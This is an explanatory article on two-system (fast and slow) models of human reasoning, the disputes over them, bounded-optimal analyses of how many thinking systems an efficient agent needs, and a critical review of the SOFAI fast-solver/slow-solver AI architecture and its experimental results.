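# Two-system (fast and slow) models of human reasoning in AI

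## What two-system models say, and why AI researchers use them

Two-system models of reasoning divide human thinking into a fast, effortless kind and a slow, effortful kind, and explain people's behaviour by how the two interact. Psychologists developed these models from the 1970s onward, at first to explain why people make mistakes on logic and probability problems. Some AI researchers now use them to design programs meant to save computation by reasoning at length only when a problem requires it. Others use them to model the people whose behaviour a program has to predict or interpret.

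System 1 is the usual name for thinking that yields an answer quickly and with little effort. System 2 is thinking that takes time and uses working memory, a small, temporary store for information. Psychologists also call System 1 "Type 1" or "intuitive", and System 2 "Type 2" or "deliberate". As an example of fast thinking, De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, describes an educated adult who can say in a split second what half of $100 is. Multiplying 17 by 24, an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, takes most people several steps. They work out that ten 24s make 240 and seven more make 168, then add the two to get 408. They have to keep the 240 in working memory while they work out the 168.

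The multiplication also shows how closely the two systems work together. In the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, Kaj Sotala writes that the step 10 × 24 = 240 comes to him almost automatically, much as 2 + 2 = 4 does. In his account, slow thinking consists largely of fast steps that working memory lets a person chain together.

### Origins

Jonathan Evans writes in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (2008) that the term "dual process" first appeared in the title of a 1975 paper he wrote with Peter Wason. The paper was about Wason's four-card selection task. Four cards on a table show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other." The right choice is A and 7, because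 only a card with an A and without a 3 can break the rule. Around 10% of participants choose those two. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the symbols mentioned in the rule.

Wason and Evans noticed that participants seemed unaware of this matching habit. When participants explained their choices, they talked about proving the rule true or false, as the instructions had asked. Wason and Evans concluded that people were using conscious reasoning to justify choices that had an unconscious cause.

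Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared people who solve the same puzzle with people who fail it, and found that the solvers have much higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The link with scores is far weaker when the rule is familiar. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, most participants see at once that they should check the beer drinkers and the people under 19. A natural interpretation is that the abstract version requires slow reasoning, which some people do better than others, while people can answer the familiar version from ordinary knowledge.

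Researchers studying learning, attention and social judgment had meanwhile proposed similar divisions, often without knowing of each other's work. In 1999 Stanovich compared a dozen or so of these theories and gave the two types of process they described the neutral names System 1 and System 2. Kahneman and his colleague Shane Frederick adopted the labels in 2002 for a theory of why people misjudge probabilities. They argued that people often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, and that slow thinking may or may not catch the substitution. Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) then made the labels widely known outside psychology.

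### The list of paired features

With the labels came a list of properties. Evans assembled a long version of it from more than a dozen theories. These are the pairs that recur most often:

| System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|
| Fast | Slow |
| Unconscious | Conscious |
| Effortless | Effortful |
| Associative (follows links learned from experience) | Rule-based |
| Automatic | Controlled |
| Many operations in parallel | One operation at a time |
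| Tied to a concrete context | Abstract |
| Unrelated to general intelligence | Related to general intelligence |

Some authors also distinguish the systems by evolutionary history, describing System 1 as old and shared with other animals and System 2 as recent and distinctively human. Evans was already sceptical of how neatly the two columns of attributes matched, and warned readers not to infer from them that the mind contains just two systems.

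Two-system theorists disagree about how the fast and slow processes interact. In a default-interventionist model, the fast process answers first, and its answer stands unless the slow process corrects it. Kahneman and Frederick, Evans, and Stanovich all hold versions of this view. In a parallel-competitive model, such as the one Steven Sloman proposed in 1996, both processes start together and any conflict between their answers is settled afterwards.

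Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, object that if the two systems run in parallel, the fast one must wait for the slow one to finish. They also think that working memory is too limited for people to use it routinely on every problem. Their best-known experimental evidence comes from syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Both logic and prior belief affect people's answers. In three experiments that Evans and two colleagues ran in 1983, participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was not.

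One system applying two conflicting rules could also produce that pattern, as Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued, and Evans and Stanovich grant that conflict alone shows only two sources of influence. They put more weight on what happens when participants must hurry or hold something else in memory while reasoning. Logical accuracy then falls and the influence of belief grows. If the burden only made the task harder, one would expect more guessing, which would weaken the influence of both logic and belief. This is decent evidence that reasoning by logic draws on a limited resource and that answering by belief mostly does not. It is weaker evidence for default intervention over a parallel model, since hurrying would also cut off the slower process if the two ran in parallel. The case for default intervention rests more on economy.

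The two-system account also leaves much unsettled. Valerie Thompson and her colleagues found that people who feel confident in a first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. De Neys goes further and questions exclusivity, the assumption that certain answers can come only from slow thinking. He also questions the standard solutions to the switch problem, which is how a reasoner knows when to start and stop thinking slowly.

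### Two processes or two brain systems

Some theorists have used "system" literally, to mean an old mind and a new mind that each have their own place in the brain. Others, including Kahneman and Sloman, use the word for little more than two ways of processing information. In *Two of What?*, Gawronski, Sherman and Trope recommend sorting such theories by the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level covers which inputs lead to which outputs, the algorithmic level covers the steps in between, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A claim about two brain systems is implementational, so it needs evidence beyond what supports an algorithmic claim about two processes.

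The brain-imaging evidence for two systems is mixed. Evans and Stanovich cite studies in which different regions are active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. But belief bias appears to arise partly in the prefrontal cortex, a region especially developed in humans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that System 1 is evolutionarily old. A 2024 meta-analysis by Gronchi and colleagues linked dual-process tasks to a network of control regions but left the distinction between the two modes ambiguous, according to *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (2026).

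The number of systems is also in doubt. Conditioned habits, emotional reactions, face recognition and well-practised skills all run without deliberate control, but they have different histories and probably different mechanisms. Stanovich came to prefer the plural and wrote of "the autonomous set of systems". Evans also doubts that slow thinking is a single system. He compares it to an ad hoc committee that draws on whatever brain regions a problem requires and then disbands. Both have stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2 and discourage others from using them. They write instead of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, terms that allow many systems to underlie each type.

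### The dispute over the list

A more basic objection is that the features in each column may not go together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that six either/or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which only two would occur if the features in each column always went together. Evans and Stanovich call this a straw man, because no theorist they know of predicts perfect alignment and hardly any theory in psychology could meet that standard.

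Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) made a stronger version of the objection. They argued that nobody had ever shown four features of a process (whether it is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient) to be correlated, even loosely. Sotala relays several of their examples. A skilled typist strikes the keys without conscious attention to them, but starts typing only intentionally. People also wrongly judge that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words that begin with K come to mind more easily. The mistaken impression is hard to resist, which is a System 1 feature, but people search their memory for such words only when they intend to answer the question, which is a System 2 feature.

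These cases show that the features don't always occur together, but not how often they occur separately. A handful of examples is too few to support Melnikoff and Bargh's stronger suggestion that the features are completely uncorrelated. They are still right to complain about the missing measurements, because if a theory's main claim is that certain properties cluster, someone should have checked whether they do.

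Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* on behalf of a group that included Evans, Stanovich and Thompson. Without defending the list, they wrote that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy and that the critics had attacked assumptions current theorists explicitly reject. They separated defining features, which determine a process's type, from typical correlates, which researchers have found or assumed to go with that type.

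Evans and Stanovich had set out the defining features in 2013:

- A Type 1 process is autonomous. It runs whenever its trigger appears, without waiting for instruction from higher-level control, and makes minimal demands on working memory.
- A Type 2 process requires working memory and involves cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes.

Sotala illustrates decoupling with an apple in a tree. A person can imagine knocking the apple down with a stone without believing that it has actually fallen. People need this ability whenever they plan by comparing possible actions.

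The theorists who wrote the reply concede that speed, effort, awareness and control need not occur together. They also acknowledge that many researchers, policy experts and even some dual-process theorists assume that they do. Researchers can therefore no longer cite these theorists to support the inference that a response was unconscious and unintended because it was fast.

In a rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh argued that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions, and so gives no theory. They also quoted passages from 2013 to 2017 in which members of the group continued to describe Type 1 processes as fast, autonomous and effortless all together. The quotations are fair. The argument about prediction is weaker, because "need not correlate" is a different claim from "does not correlate". A process that requires a store holding only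 a few items should be slow, proceed step by step, and work less well when something else occupies the store. The syllogism experiments support the last of these predictions. In an earlier exchange with critics, *Theory and Metatheory in the Study of Dual Processing*, Evans and Stanovich had argued that falsifiable predictions come from models of particular tasks, not from the broad framework.

*Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information Processing Acts* (Nadurak, 2021) collects objections to using working memory to separate fast from slow thinking. Several psychologists hold that every process uses some working memory, and Evans and Stanovich's own phrase, "minimal demands", seems to admit this. If so, the difference is one of degree. Nadurak would separate the two by conscious control instead, but Thompson had already rejected that criterion because slow thinking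 can itself start automatically. De Neys concluded in 2021 that experiments cannot settle whether there is one kind of process or two. Dewey, in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, agrees only if the debate is about defining properties.

Evans and Stanovich reject outright the pairing of slow thinking with correct answers. Fast responses work well in what the two call a benign environment, where there are reliable cues that a person has practised using and nobody exploits that person's reliance on them. Fast responses fail in a hostile environment, where such cues are missing or somebody, such as an advertiser, has arranged them for his own benefit. Slow thinking also fails when a person applies the wrong rule or makes a mistake in applying the right one.

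The word "conscious" needs the same caution, especially when applied to machines. Evans and Stanovich do not use consciousness to define Type 2 processing, because the definition of consciousness is disputed and both types of processing have conscious and unconscious aspects. A program may take longer over hard problems, store intermediate results and compare simulated outcomes. Calling this "System 2" means that it resembles slow human reasoning in how it computes, which is not evidence that the program is aware of anything.

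### Designing an agent and modelling a person

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) argued for designing AI systems around the division. They reasoned that people could adapt, generalise and apply common sense in ways that AI systems could not, and that building the causes of these abilities into a machine might give it the same abilities. In what they called a very loose parallel, they compared machine learning to System 1, because it builds quick and imprecise models from data, and logic, search and planning to System 2.

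They acknowledged that the parallel between human and machine reasoning has limits. Human System 1 has a grasp of cause and effect that they found missing from the machine learning of the time. A person can attend to only one hard problem at a time, whereas a machine might work on several at once, and they left open whether engineers should copy the human limit. They also wanted a program to recognise for itself when to switch methods, for example when the fast method finds no answer, a mistake would be dangerous, or someone will ask for an explanation. Several of the group later built SOFAI, an architecture with a fast solver, a slow solver and a monitor that chooses between them.

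Booch and colleagues state that the two systems are "metaphors and short-hands for two broad classes of information processing". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making in AI, likewise uses the framework as an organizing metaphor and cautions against treating the systems as sharply bounded modules. A metaphor is enough for design purposes, because an engineer can run a method that needs little compute before one that needs more without holding any view about the brain. Psychologists' disagreement over the list does not affect the result.

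Whether the division accurately describes people matters much more to someone who uses it as a human model, meaning the assumptions an AI system makes about how a person's beliefs and wants produce behaviour. Suppose a shopping assistant observes that a customer buys sweets displayed beside the till. It will infer a settled preference for sweets if it treats the purchase as a considered choice, but much less if it treats the purchase as a fast response to a cue the shop placed there. Which inference is right depends on facts about the customer.

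Designers and modellers therefore judge two-system models differently. Designers ask whether the agent solves more problems, or solves them with less time and computation. Modellers ask whether the representation predicts what people do, including their errors, their hesitations and what changes when they are tired or hurried. A pocket calculator that always returns 408 for 17 × 24 works perfectly, but it is a poor model of a person doing mental arithmetic because it doesn't predict the wrong answers people give when hurried.

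Researchers sometimes do not separate using two-system models to design a program from claiming that the program reasons as people do. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) presents a program that solves a well-known set of visual puzzles, and describes how it works in terms of System 1 and System 2 to support its "cognitive plausibility". The comparison makes the program easier to follow, but the program's score only measures how well the design works. Testing whether people solve the puzzles in the same way would require comparing the program's mistakes and timing with theirs.

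The inference also fails in the other direction. Even if people do answer by intuition first and correct themselves afterwards, they do so with a small working memory and a single stream of attention, and a machine with different limits may do better with another arrangement. A correct division by speed and effort would also leave out some of what a modeller needs. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) treats dual-process theory as a low-dimensional approximation of how one person infers. People also differ in what they are trying to estimate and in which errors they consider serious, so two customers may deliberate equally long over the same purchase, one to avoid overspending and the other to avoid an unreliable product.

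## How many thinking systems an efficient agent should have

Psychologists proposed two systems after observing how people reason, and especially how they go wrong. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), Milli, Lieder and Griffiths started instead from an agent with limited resources for thinking and worked out how many systems would serve it best. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021), the three asked why there should be two systems "rather than, say, one or 93".

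Having two systems can be a good compromise. An agent with many systems can closely match the amount of thinking to each problem, but it has to spend time and effort deciding which system to use. An agent with one system avoids this decision but thinks equally hard about every problem.

### Bounded optimality and metareasoning

In the classical theory of rational choice, a person takes the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over every possible outcome o, of the outcome's value u(o) times its probability p(o|a). The theory ignores the work of computing this sum, which for many real problems would take far too long for any brain or computer. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) also point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that people's choices depart systematically from the theory.

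Bounded optimality is a standard that accounts for the computation an agent has to do. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. For chess on a cheap phone with two minutes per move, the bounded-optimal program is the one that wins most often within those limits, even if a larger computer could often find better moves. Some program always meets this standard, even if no program the phone can run plays perfect chess.

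Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the idea of bounded optimality for AI in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They showed that one can construct programs and prove them bounded-optimal, and they identified a class of designs whose best configuration can be found efficiently. They also proposed that AI as a whole could usefully be described as the study of bounded optimality, though they said this claim might not stand the test of time. Lieder and Griffiths later applied the same standard to people, calling it resource rationality, and wrote a book about it with Frederick Callaway, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2026).

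Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes rational metareasoning as weighing the harm that errors might do against the time and effort of the computations that could prevent them. A chess player who has found a good move benefits from thinking for another minute only if that might turn up a better move and the minute wouldn't be more useful later in the game.

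Deciding how to think also takes thinking. *Metareasoning for planning under uncertainty* proves that optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than the planning it governs, but the extra work still makes optimal metareasoning impractical. It also raises the problem of how long to spend on metareasoning, then how long to spend on deciding that, and so on. De Neys raises a closely related problem for human reasoners, called the switch problem.

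Milli and colleagues proposed that people might avoid most of this work by keeping only a few systems, each of which performs a different amount of computation. The agent then only has to pick a system for each problem, instead of judging the worth of every computation it could perform. A two-system model is the special case in which the agent has two systems.

That leaves the choice of the set. In a simplified notation, which is not Milli and colleagues' own, the value of a set of systems M is

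V(M) = E[r(x, m) − c(m)] − k(M)

Here x is a problem from the environment, and m is the system the agent picks for it. The term r(x, m) is the expected reward from that system's answer, c(m) is the penalty for running the system, and E is the average over all the problems the agent meets. The penalty for choosing among systems is k(M), which grows with the size of the set. Adding a system can raise the average, because some problems may get a more suitable amount of thought, but it also raises k(M). The best set is the one with the largest V.

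### A single choice and a chain of choices

Milli and colleagues studied this trade-off in two settings. The simpler one is a one-shot decision between two alternatives, such as whether to take the bus or the train. An agent can think more by imagining more ways each option might turn out. Suppose, for illustration, that each imagined outcome favours the better option 70% of the time, and the agent goes with the majority. It chooses correctly 70% of the time with one imagined outcome, 78% with three, and 84% with five. The gains shrink, so at some point imagining more outcomes is no longer worth the extra time.

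That point can depend on the details of a model. In *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, Icard used simulations to revisit an earlier analysis of how many such samples a person should draw, and found that the answer became more complicated when he added further considerations.

The other setting is planning in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a chain of choices with uncertain results. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the cost (or reward) of each step. A courier crossing a town gives an example. The states are junctions, the actions are the roads leading out of them, the probabilities cover the chance that a road is blocked, and the costs are minutes. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken there, however the courier reached the junction.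 To plan well is to find, for every state, the action that makes the following sum smallest:

cost of this step + expected cost of the best route from wherever it leads

Calculating the second part requires further sums of the same kind, so the work grows quickly as the courier looks further ahead. With three roads at each junction and two possible results for each road, there are six futures one junction ahead and 1,296 four junctions ahead. A fast system might look only at the next junction, while a slow one looks several junctions further.

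In both settings, the best number of systems depended on how much the environment varied and how much effort it took to choose between systems. If all problems are alike, one amount of thinking suits them all and a second system is useless. If problems vary a great deal and choosing takes no effort, having more systems can only help the agent.

When two systems were best, one was fast and prone to error and the other slow and accurate, which matches the psychologists' description. Milli and colleagues had not specified what the systems should be like, so the best pair could have been two moderately careful ones. This makes the match more interesting than the number of systems alone. *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* reports that under a plausible range of conditions, the best fast system does not deliberate at all.

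The match covers only some of the traits that psychologists have attributed to the two systems. Systems that differ in how much they compute will differ in speed, effort and average accuracy. But the trade-off does not imply that one of them is unconscious, associative or tied to a concrete context. It also does not explain why slow thinking sometimes does worse than fast thinking.

### An invented example

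To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose that half of an agent's problems are easy, half are hard, and each correct answer earns 1 point. Fast thinking gets 95% of the easy problems and 55% of the hard ones right, with no deduction. Slow thinking gets 97% and 90% right, but each use deducts 0.20 points. An agent that has both loses another 0.03 points per problem for choosing between them.

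| Arrangement | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average, less the cost of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alone | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Slow alone | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.735 |
| Both, always choosing correctly | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| Both, choosing wrongly a quarter of the time | 0.905 | 0.663 | 0.754 |
| Both, choosing at random | 0.86 | 0.625 | 0.71 |

An agent that always chooses the right system clearly does better with both systems than with either alone. Most of this advantage disappears if it sends a quarter of its problems to the wrong system, and above an error rate of about 27% it would do better without slow thinking. The accuracy of the choice therefore matters at least as much as the resources needed to make it. Thompson's finding about confidence looks worrying because, where confidence is unrelated to accuracy, an agent that relied on it would be choosing at random and would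 do worse than with either system alone.

An agent benefits from having both a fast and a slow system only when its problems vary enough in difficulty. If it always chooses the right system for each problem, having both is best when between 20% and 83% of the problems are hard. Below that range it should only think fast, and above it only slowly, because the exceptions are too rare to be worth checking for. If the agent chooses wrongly a quarter of the time, the range shrinks to between 48% and 61%. When half the problems are hard and the agent always chooses correctly, having both systems is best only if the penalty for slow thinking is between 0.08 and 0.29, so an agent under severe time pressure or with time to spare should have only one.

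The table is unfair to single systems because it includes only the two extremes. Suppose a compromise system gets 96% of easy problems and 75% of hard ones right, at a cost of 0.08. It scores 0.775, which is less than the pair scores with perfect choice, but more than the pair scores if it chooses the wrong system more than about 12% of the time. A fair comparison therefore has to include the best single system available, not just each half of the pair.

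Adding the compromise as a third system would gain nothing, because fast thinking does better on easy problems and slow thinking does better on hard ones. More generally, if an agent always chooses the best system for each problem, a system is useful only if it is the best one for some kind of problem. An example with only two kinds of problem therefore rules out any benefit from a third system by design. Real problems vary in difficulty by degrees, and how many systems suit them depends on how quickly choosing becomes harder as systems are added, which a researcher would have to measure.

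### From an efficient design to a human mind

Milli and colleagues establish when two systems would be efficient. To conclude that people have two, we would also need to know that human life meets those conditions and that human minds are close to optimal. In the abstract of their 2021 paper, they are suitably cautious and conclude only that a dual-process architecture "might reflect" a rational trade-off.

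The conditions are hard to check because someone would have to measure how much everyday problems vary in the thinking they require, and how much effort people spend choosing between ways of thinking. That effort may change with experience. Lieder's thesis, *Beyond bounded rationality* (2018), treats people as having many heuristics, or mental shortcuts, and reports experiments in which participants gradually learned which ones best balanced speed and accuracy. If experience makes choosing easier and more reliable, the argument for a small set weakens, and a practised person could efficiently use more systems than a beginner. Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum have since proposed that people combine such learning with a limited amount of evaluation on the spot, which matters most when there are many possible strategies and assessing each one takes a lot of effort.

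Most models of human metareasoning also assume that a person already knows how the environment behaves, including the odds of each result. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) relaxes this assumption for a simple gambling task, where the agent must learn how often each option pays out. Even for this simple task, the solutions are approximate. A person who does not yet know whether hard problems are common cannot work out how many systems to have, although evolution or long experience might have already set the number.

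Lieder compared people's choices among several risky options with the best heuristics for a mind of limited resources. He estimated that human decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be, and he takes this as evidence against the view that people are fundamentally irrational. But the shortfall also makes it less safe to infer the structure of the mind from what is optimal. In the invented example, fast thinking alone earns 94% of what the pair earns with perfect choice. The two percentages measure different things, but they show that a mind could be fairly efficient and still have the wrong number of systems.

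*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for having two systems. It uses a rule from statistics that favours whichever account takes the least information to state, counting both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. A habit takes less information to describe than a detailed policy for every circumstance, so the rule gives a reason for simple and complex mechanisms to exist side by side that is separate from the effort of choosing between them.

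Jolly and Chang (2019) observe that psychological theories since Plato have tended to have very few dimensions, typically two, although the mind is enormously complex. They suggest that the theorists' own cognitive limits are the reason. If they are right, a proof that two systems can be efficient does not explain why psychologists so often propose two.

The formal argument is still useful for understanding people. As Lieder and Griffiths note, infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, and asking which would be efficient helps decide which to test first. Unlike the verbal theories, the argument also predicts that people should have more ways of thinking if their problems vary more or if they can choose between ways of thinking with less effort. Psychologists cannot test this prediction because they have no method of counting systems. It would be easier to test whether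 people think slowly when it is worth the effort, and experiments on how people decide to deliberate come closer to testing that.

Engineers are better placed because they can measure every quantity in the trade-off. They can time each solver, count its mistakes on a sample of problems, and record how often the monitor picks the wrong solver. These measurements are needed to interpret the savings reported for an agent like SOFAI. Engineers can also change the number of solvers and observe the effect, which nobody can do with a person.

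## SOFAI, an agent with a fast solver, a slow solver and a monitor

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, is a design for an agent that answers from past experience when it can and reasons at length only when that seems worthwhile. Researchers at IBM and several universities have built versions that cross a grid, plan sequences of actions, colour graphs and debug code. Each version has a fast solver, a slow solver and a monitor called the metacognitive agent.

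Every incoming problem triggers the fast solver, and the slow solver runs only if the monitor calls it. Psychologists call this a default-interventionist design. "Fast" and "slow" refer to methods more than to speeds. Fast solvers usually use machine learning, while slow ones usually use explicit rules. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025), the group's overview of the project, does not assume that slow solvers give better answers, or even that they always take longer.

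### The monitor's two-phase test

The fast solver gives the monitor an answer and a confidence level, which the program calculates differently for different solvers. For a language model that writes plans, *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) averages the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text in its answer. For an agent moving on a grid, *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) uses how often the agent has already chosen the same move from the same cell and how much the resulting rewards varied. Under that formula, a move the agent has made many times with consistently bad results can receive high confidence.

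In the first phase, the monitor checks whether the fast answer is good enough. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the full procedure for an agent moving through a grid. The monitor takes the lower of two values, the fast solver's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no rule, and compares it with a risk-aversion setting. It also compares the reward collected on the current path with the average for earlier paths that reached the same cell. If both comparisons are favourable, the agent makes the fast solver's move.

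Otherwise the monitor starts the second phase, which weighs the expected benefit of slow thinking against its cost. The cost is a fraction of the time that remains:

cost = slow solver's usual time per move ÷ time left

If this is more than 1, there is no time for the slow solver and the agent makes the fast move. If there is time, the monitor calls the slow solver when

expected reward with the slow solver − expected reward of the fast move ≥ cost − reflection adjustment

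The program rescales the difference in reward to compare it with the cost. As an invented example, suppose the rescaled gain is 0.3, the slow solver usually takes 2 seconds and the reflection adjustment is zero. With 10 seconds left, the cost is 0.2, so the monitor calls the slow solver. With 4 seconds left, the cost is 0.5, so the agent keeps the fast move. The comparison leaves out the fast solver's time because that solver has already finished.

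This is a simple form of metareasoning and one solution to the switch problem. The monitor can judge whether slow thinking is worthwhile without doing any, because it looks up what the slow solver has achieved from the same cell before. To build up these records, it occasionally chooses a solver at random. The method only works if problems recur, as they do in a grid with few cells that the agent revisits hundreds of times. An agent facing a new kind of problem has no records to consult.

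### Reflection and learning

Between problems, the monitor adjusts how readily it calls the slow solver. After every 25 paths across the grid, it reviews the most recent 20% of the stored paths. It keeps each path up to the first move the fast solver made and has the slow solver complete the rest alone. If the rebuilt paths score better than the originals, the reflection adjustment goes up, which makes the monitor call the slow solver for smaller expected gains.

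In Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' results, reflection improved the average reward in 23 of 30 settings and increased computing time in all 30, although they write that it improved every measure of performance at every setting.

The learning stage comes after each path that reaches the goal. For every cell on the path, the monitor records the move, any penalty, where the agent landed, how long the decision took and which solver chose the move. The fast solver consults this record, including the slow solver's moves. The researchers did not retrain the fast solver in the grid experiments, so it improved only because it had more entries to consult.

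### Crossing a grid

In the grid experiment, the agent starts with no information about where the goal is or which cells and moves carry penalties. It loses 4 points for each step and 50 for breaking a rule, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. About one move in ten takes the agent somewhere other than the cell it chose.

The fast solver picks the move with the best record. The slow solver uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people choose among several options. In the model, attention switches between considerations (here, obeying the rules and keeping the path short) until the accumulated preference for one option passes a threshold. The slow solver starts with an advantage because its ratings of the moves come from an earlier round of trial-and-error learning on the grid.

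The researchers generated 10 grids at random and 500 paths on each. These are the averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Length (steps) | Reward | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 21.55 (33.29) | −621.68 (891.34) | 26.28 (110.19) |
| Slow solver alone | 11.47 (16.25) | −208.07 (436.69) | 235.84 (337.64) |
| SOFAI | 16.31 (27.82) | −156.37 (283.48) | 99.61 (239.41) |

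SOFAI lost about a quarter fewer points than the slow solver and took 58% less time, but its paths were longer. It beat the fast solver on path length and reward but took about four times as long. These results in the table contradict the group's overview, which states that SOFAI is better than either solver alone "in all the considered criteria".

Every standard deviation in the table is larger than the size of the average beside it, so individual paths varied widely. The 5,000 paths are not independent, because 500 share each grid and SOFAI's later paths build on its earlier ones. If they were independent, the 52-point difference between SOFAI and the slow solver would still be far too large to be due to chance. But with only ten grids, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

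The results also depend on the fast solver. The version in the table always picks the move with the best record and sometimes gets stuck in loops. When Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues made a quarter of its moves random, SOFAI averaged 9.44 steps, a reward of −121.50 and 69.55 milliseconds, better than the slow solver on all three measures.

They then ran further experiments on a newer computer, and the ranking changed. With the same number of penalised moves as before, the slow solver alone averaged a reward of −157.71 and 10.36 steps. In all 30 settings, SOFAI was faster than the slow solver but had a worse reward and longer paths. With one fewer penalised move, SOFAI's best average reward was about the same as the slow solver's, −38 against −40. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that SOFAI saves time on the grid than that it finds better paths.

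### When the combination saves time

The fast solver has to run on every problem, but it spares the agent slow thinking only on the problems where the monitor accepts its answer. Ignoring the monitor's own running time, the average saving per problem is

saving = p × S − F

where p is the share of problems on which the monitor accepts the fast answer, S is the average time the slow solver would have needed for those problems, and F is the fast solver's average time over all problems. S tends to be low, because the problems that a fast solver gets right are often ones that a slow solver also finishes quickly.

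In the group's planning experiment, the fast solver was Plansformer, a language model that researchers had trained further on planning problems. The slow solver was one of two conventional planning programs, FastDownward or LPG. The experiment used 100 problems from each of six standard domains, including stacking blocks and the Tower of Hanoi, and each solver had 60 seconds per problem. The monitor simulated Plansformer's plan and accepted it only if it achieved every goal. Otherwise the monitor called the slow planner if there was time, so it never reached the second phase of its test.

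| | Average time (seconds) | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.21 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| FastDownward alone | 17.07 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LPG alone | 0.66 | 100% | 45.5% |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 8.72 | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.2% |

LPG, although used as a slow solver, took less than a third of Plansformer's time. Running Plansformer first could therefore only delay the answer, but it produced many more plans of the shortest possible length. With FastDownward as the slow solver, SOFAI took half as long on average as FastDownward alone. The whole saving came from two domains in which FastDownward often ran out of time. In the other four, FastDownward alone solved every problem in about a tenth of a second, while SOFAI took about two seconds.

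Results like these also depend on how good an answer has to be. In an earlier experiment, Fabiano and colleagues accepted any fast plan that met at least half of the goals. On 700 block-stacking problems, SOFAI solved 671 by that standard and FastDownward 586, but SOFAI took longer on average (18.5 seconds against 12.3). They also tried 240 problems in which an agent has to plan around what other agents know. A conventional planner solved 149 of these and SOFAI solved 222, in about a third of the time. But SOFAI still solved 181 when the fast solver reused a random plan from memory, so much of the improvement came from accepting partial solutions.

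*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) tested a similar design on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It paired the same kind of fast neural network with each of two slow solvers. The first optimises the route several steps ahead and took 5,708 milliseconds on average. Trying the network first cut this to 4,979. The second makes only local corrections and took 657 milliseconds, and trying the network first raised this to 983. Success rates rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.1% with the first solver and from 82.0% to 84.1% with the second, but the routes were less smooth, less direct or closer to obstacles.

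The monitor in these robot experiments accepted a route only after checking that it reached the goal without a collision. Yan and colleagues also calculated a confidence score for the network. They considered using it to decide when a rejected route would make a good starting point for the slow solver, but found the score too unreliable.

### Giving a language model several attempts

In the versions described so far, a fast solver gets one attempt before the monitor turns to the slow one. In *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues, 2024), the fast solver is a language model that can try several times. It must give every point in a network one of a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. After a failed attempt, the monitor shows the model which linked points have the same colour. If five rounds bring no improvement,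 the monitor calls a conventional solver.

Khandelwal and colleagues report that SOFAI's success rate was 10.5% higher than the conventional solver's and its times were up to 30% shorter. Nearly all of the improvement in success came from graphs that have no valid colouring. On graphs that could be coloured, SOFAI was never more than about two percentage points ahead. The correct answer for a graph with no valid colouring is "not solvable", and the language model could give it without proof, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A program that always answered "not solvable" would have scored 100% on these graphs. They also counted a problem as solved if any one of three runs succeeded.

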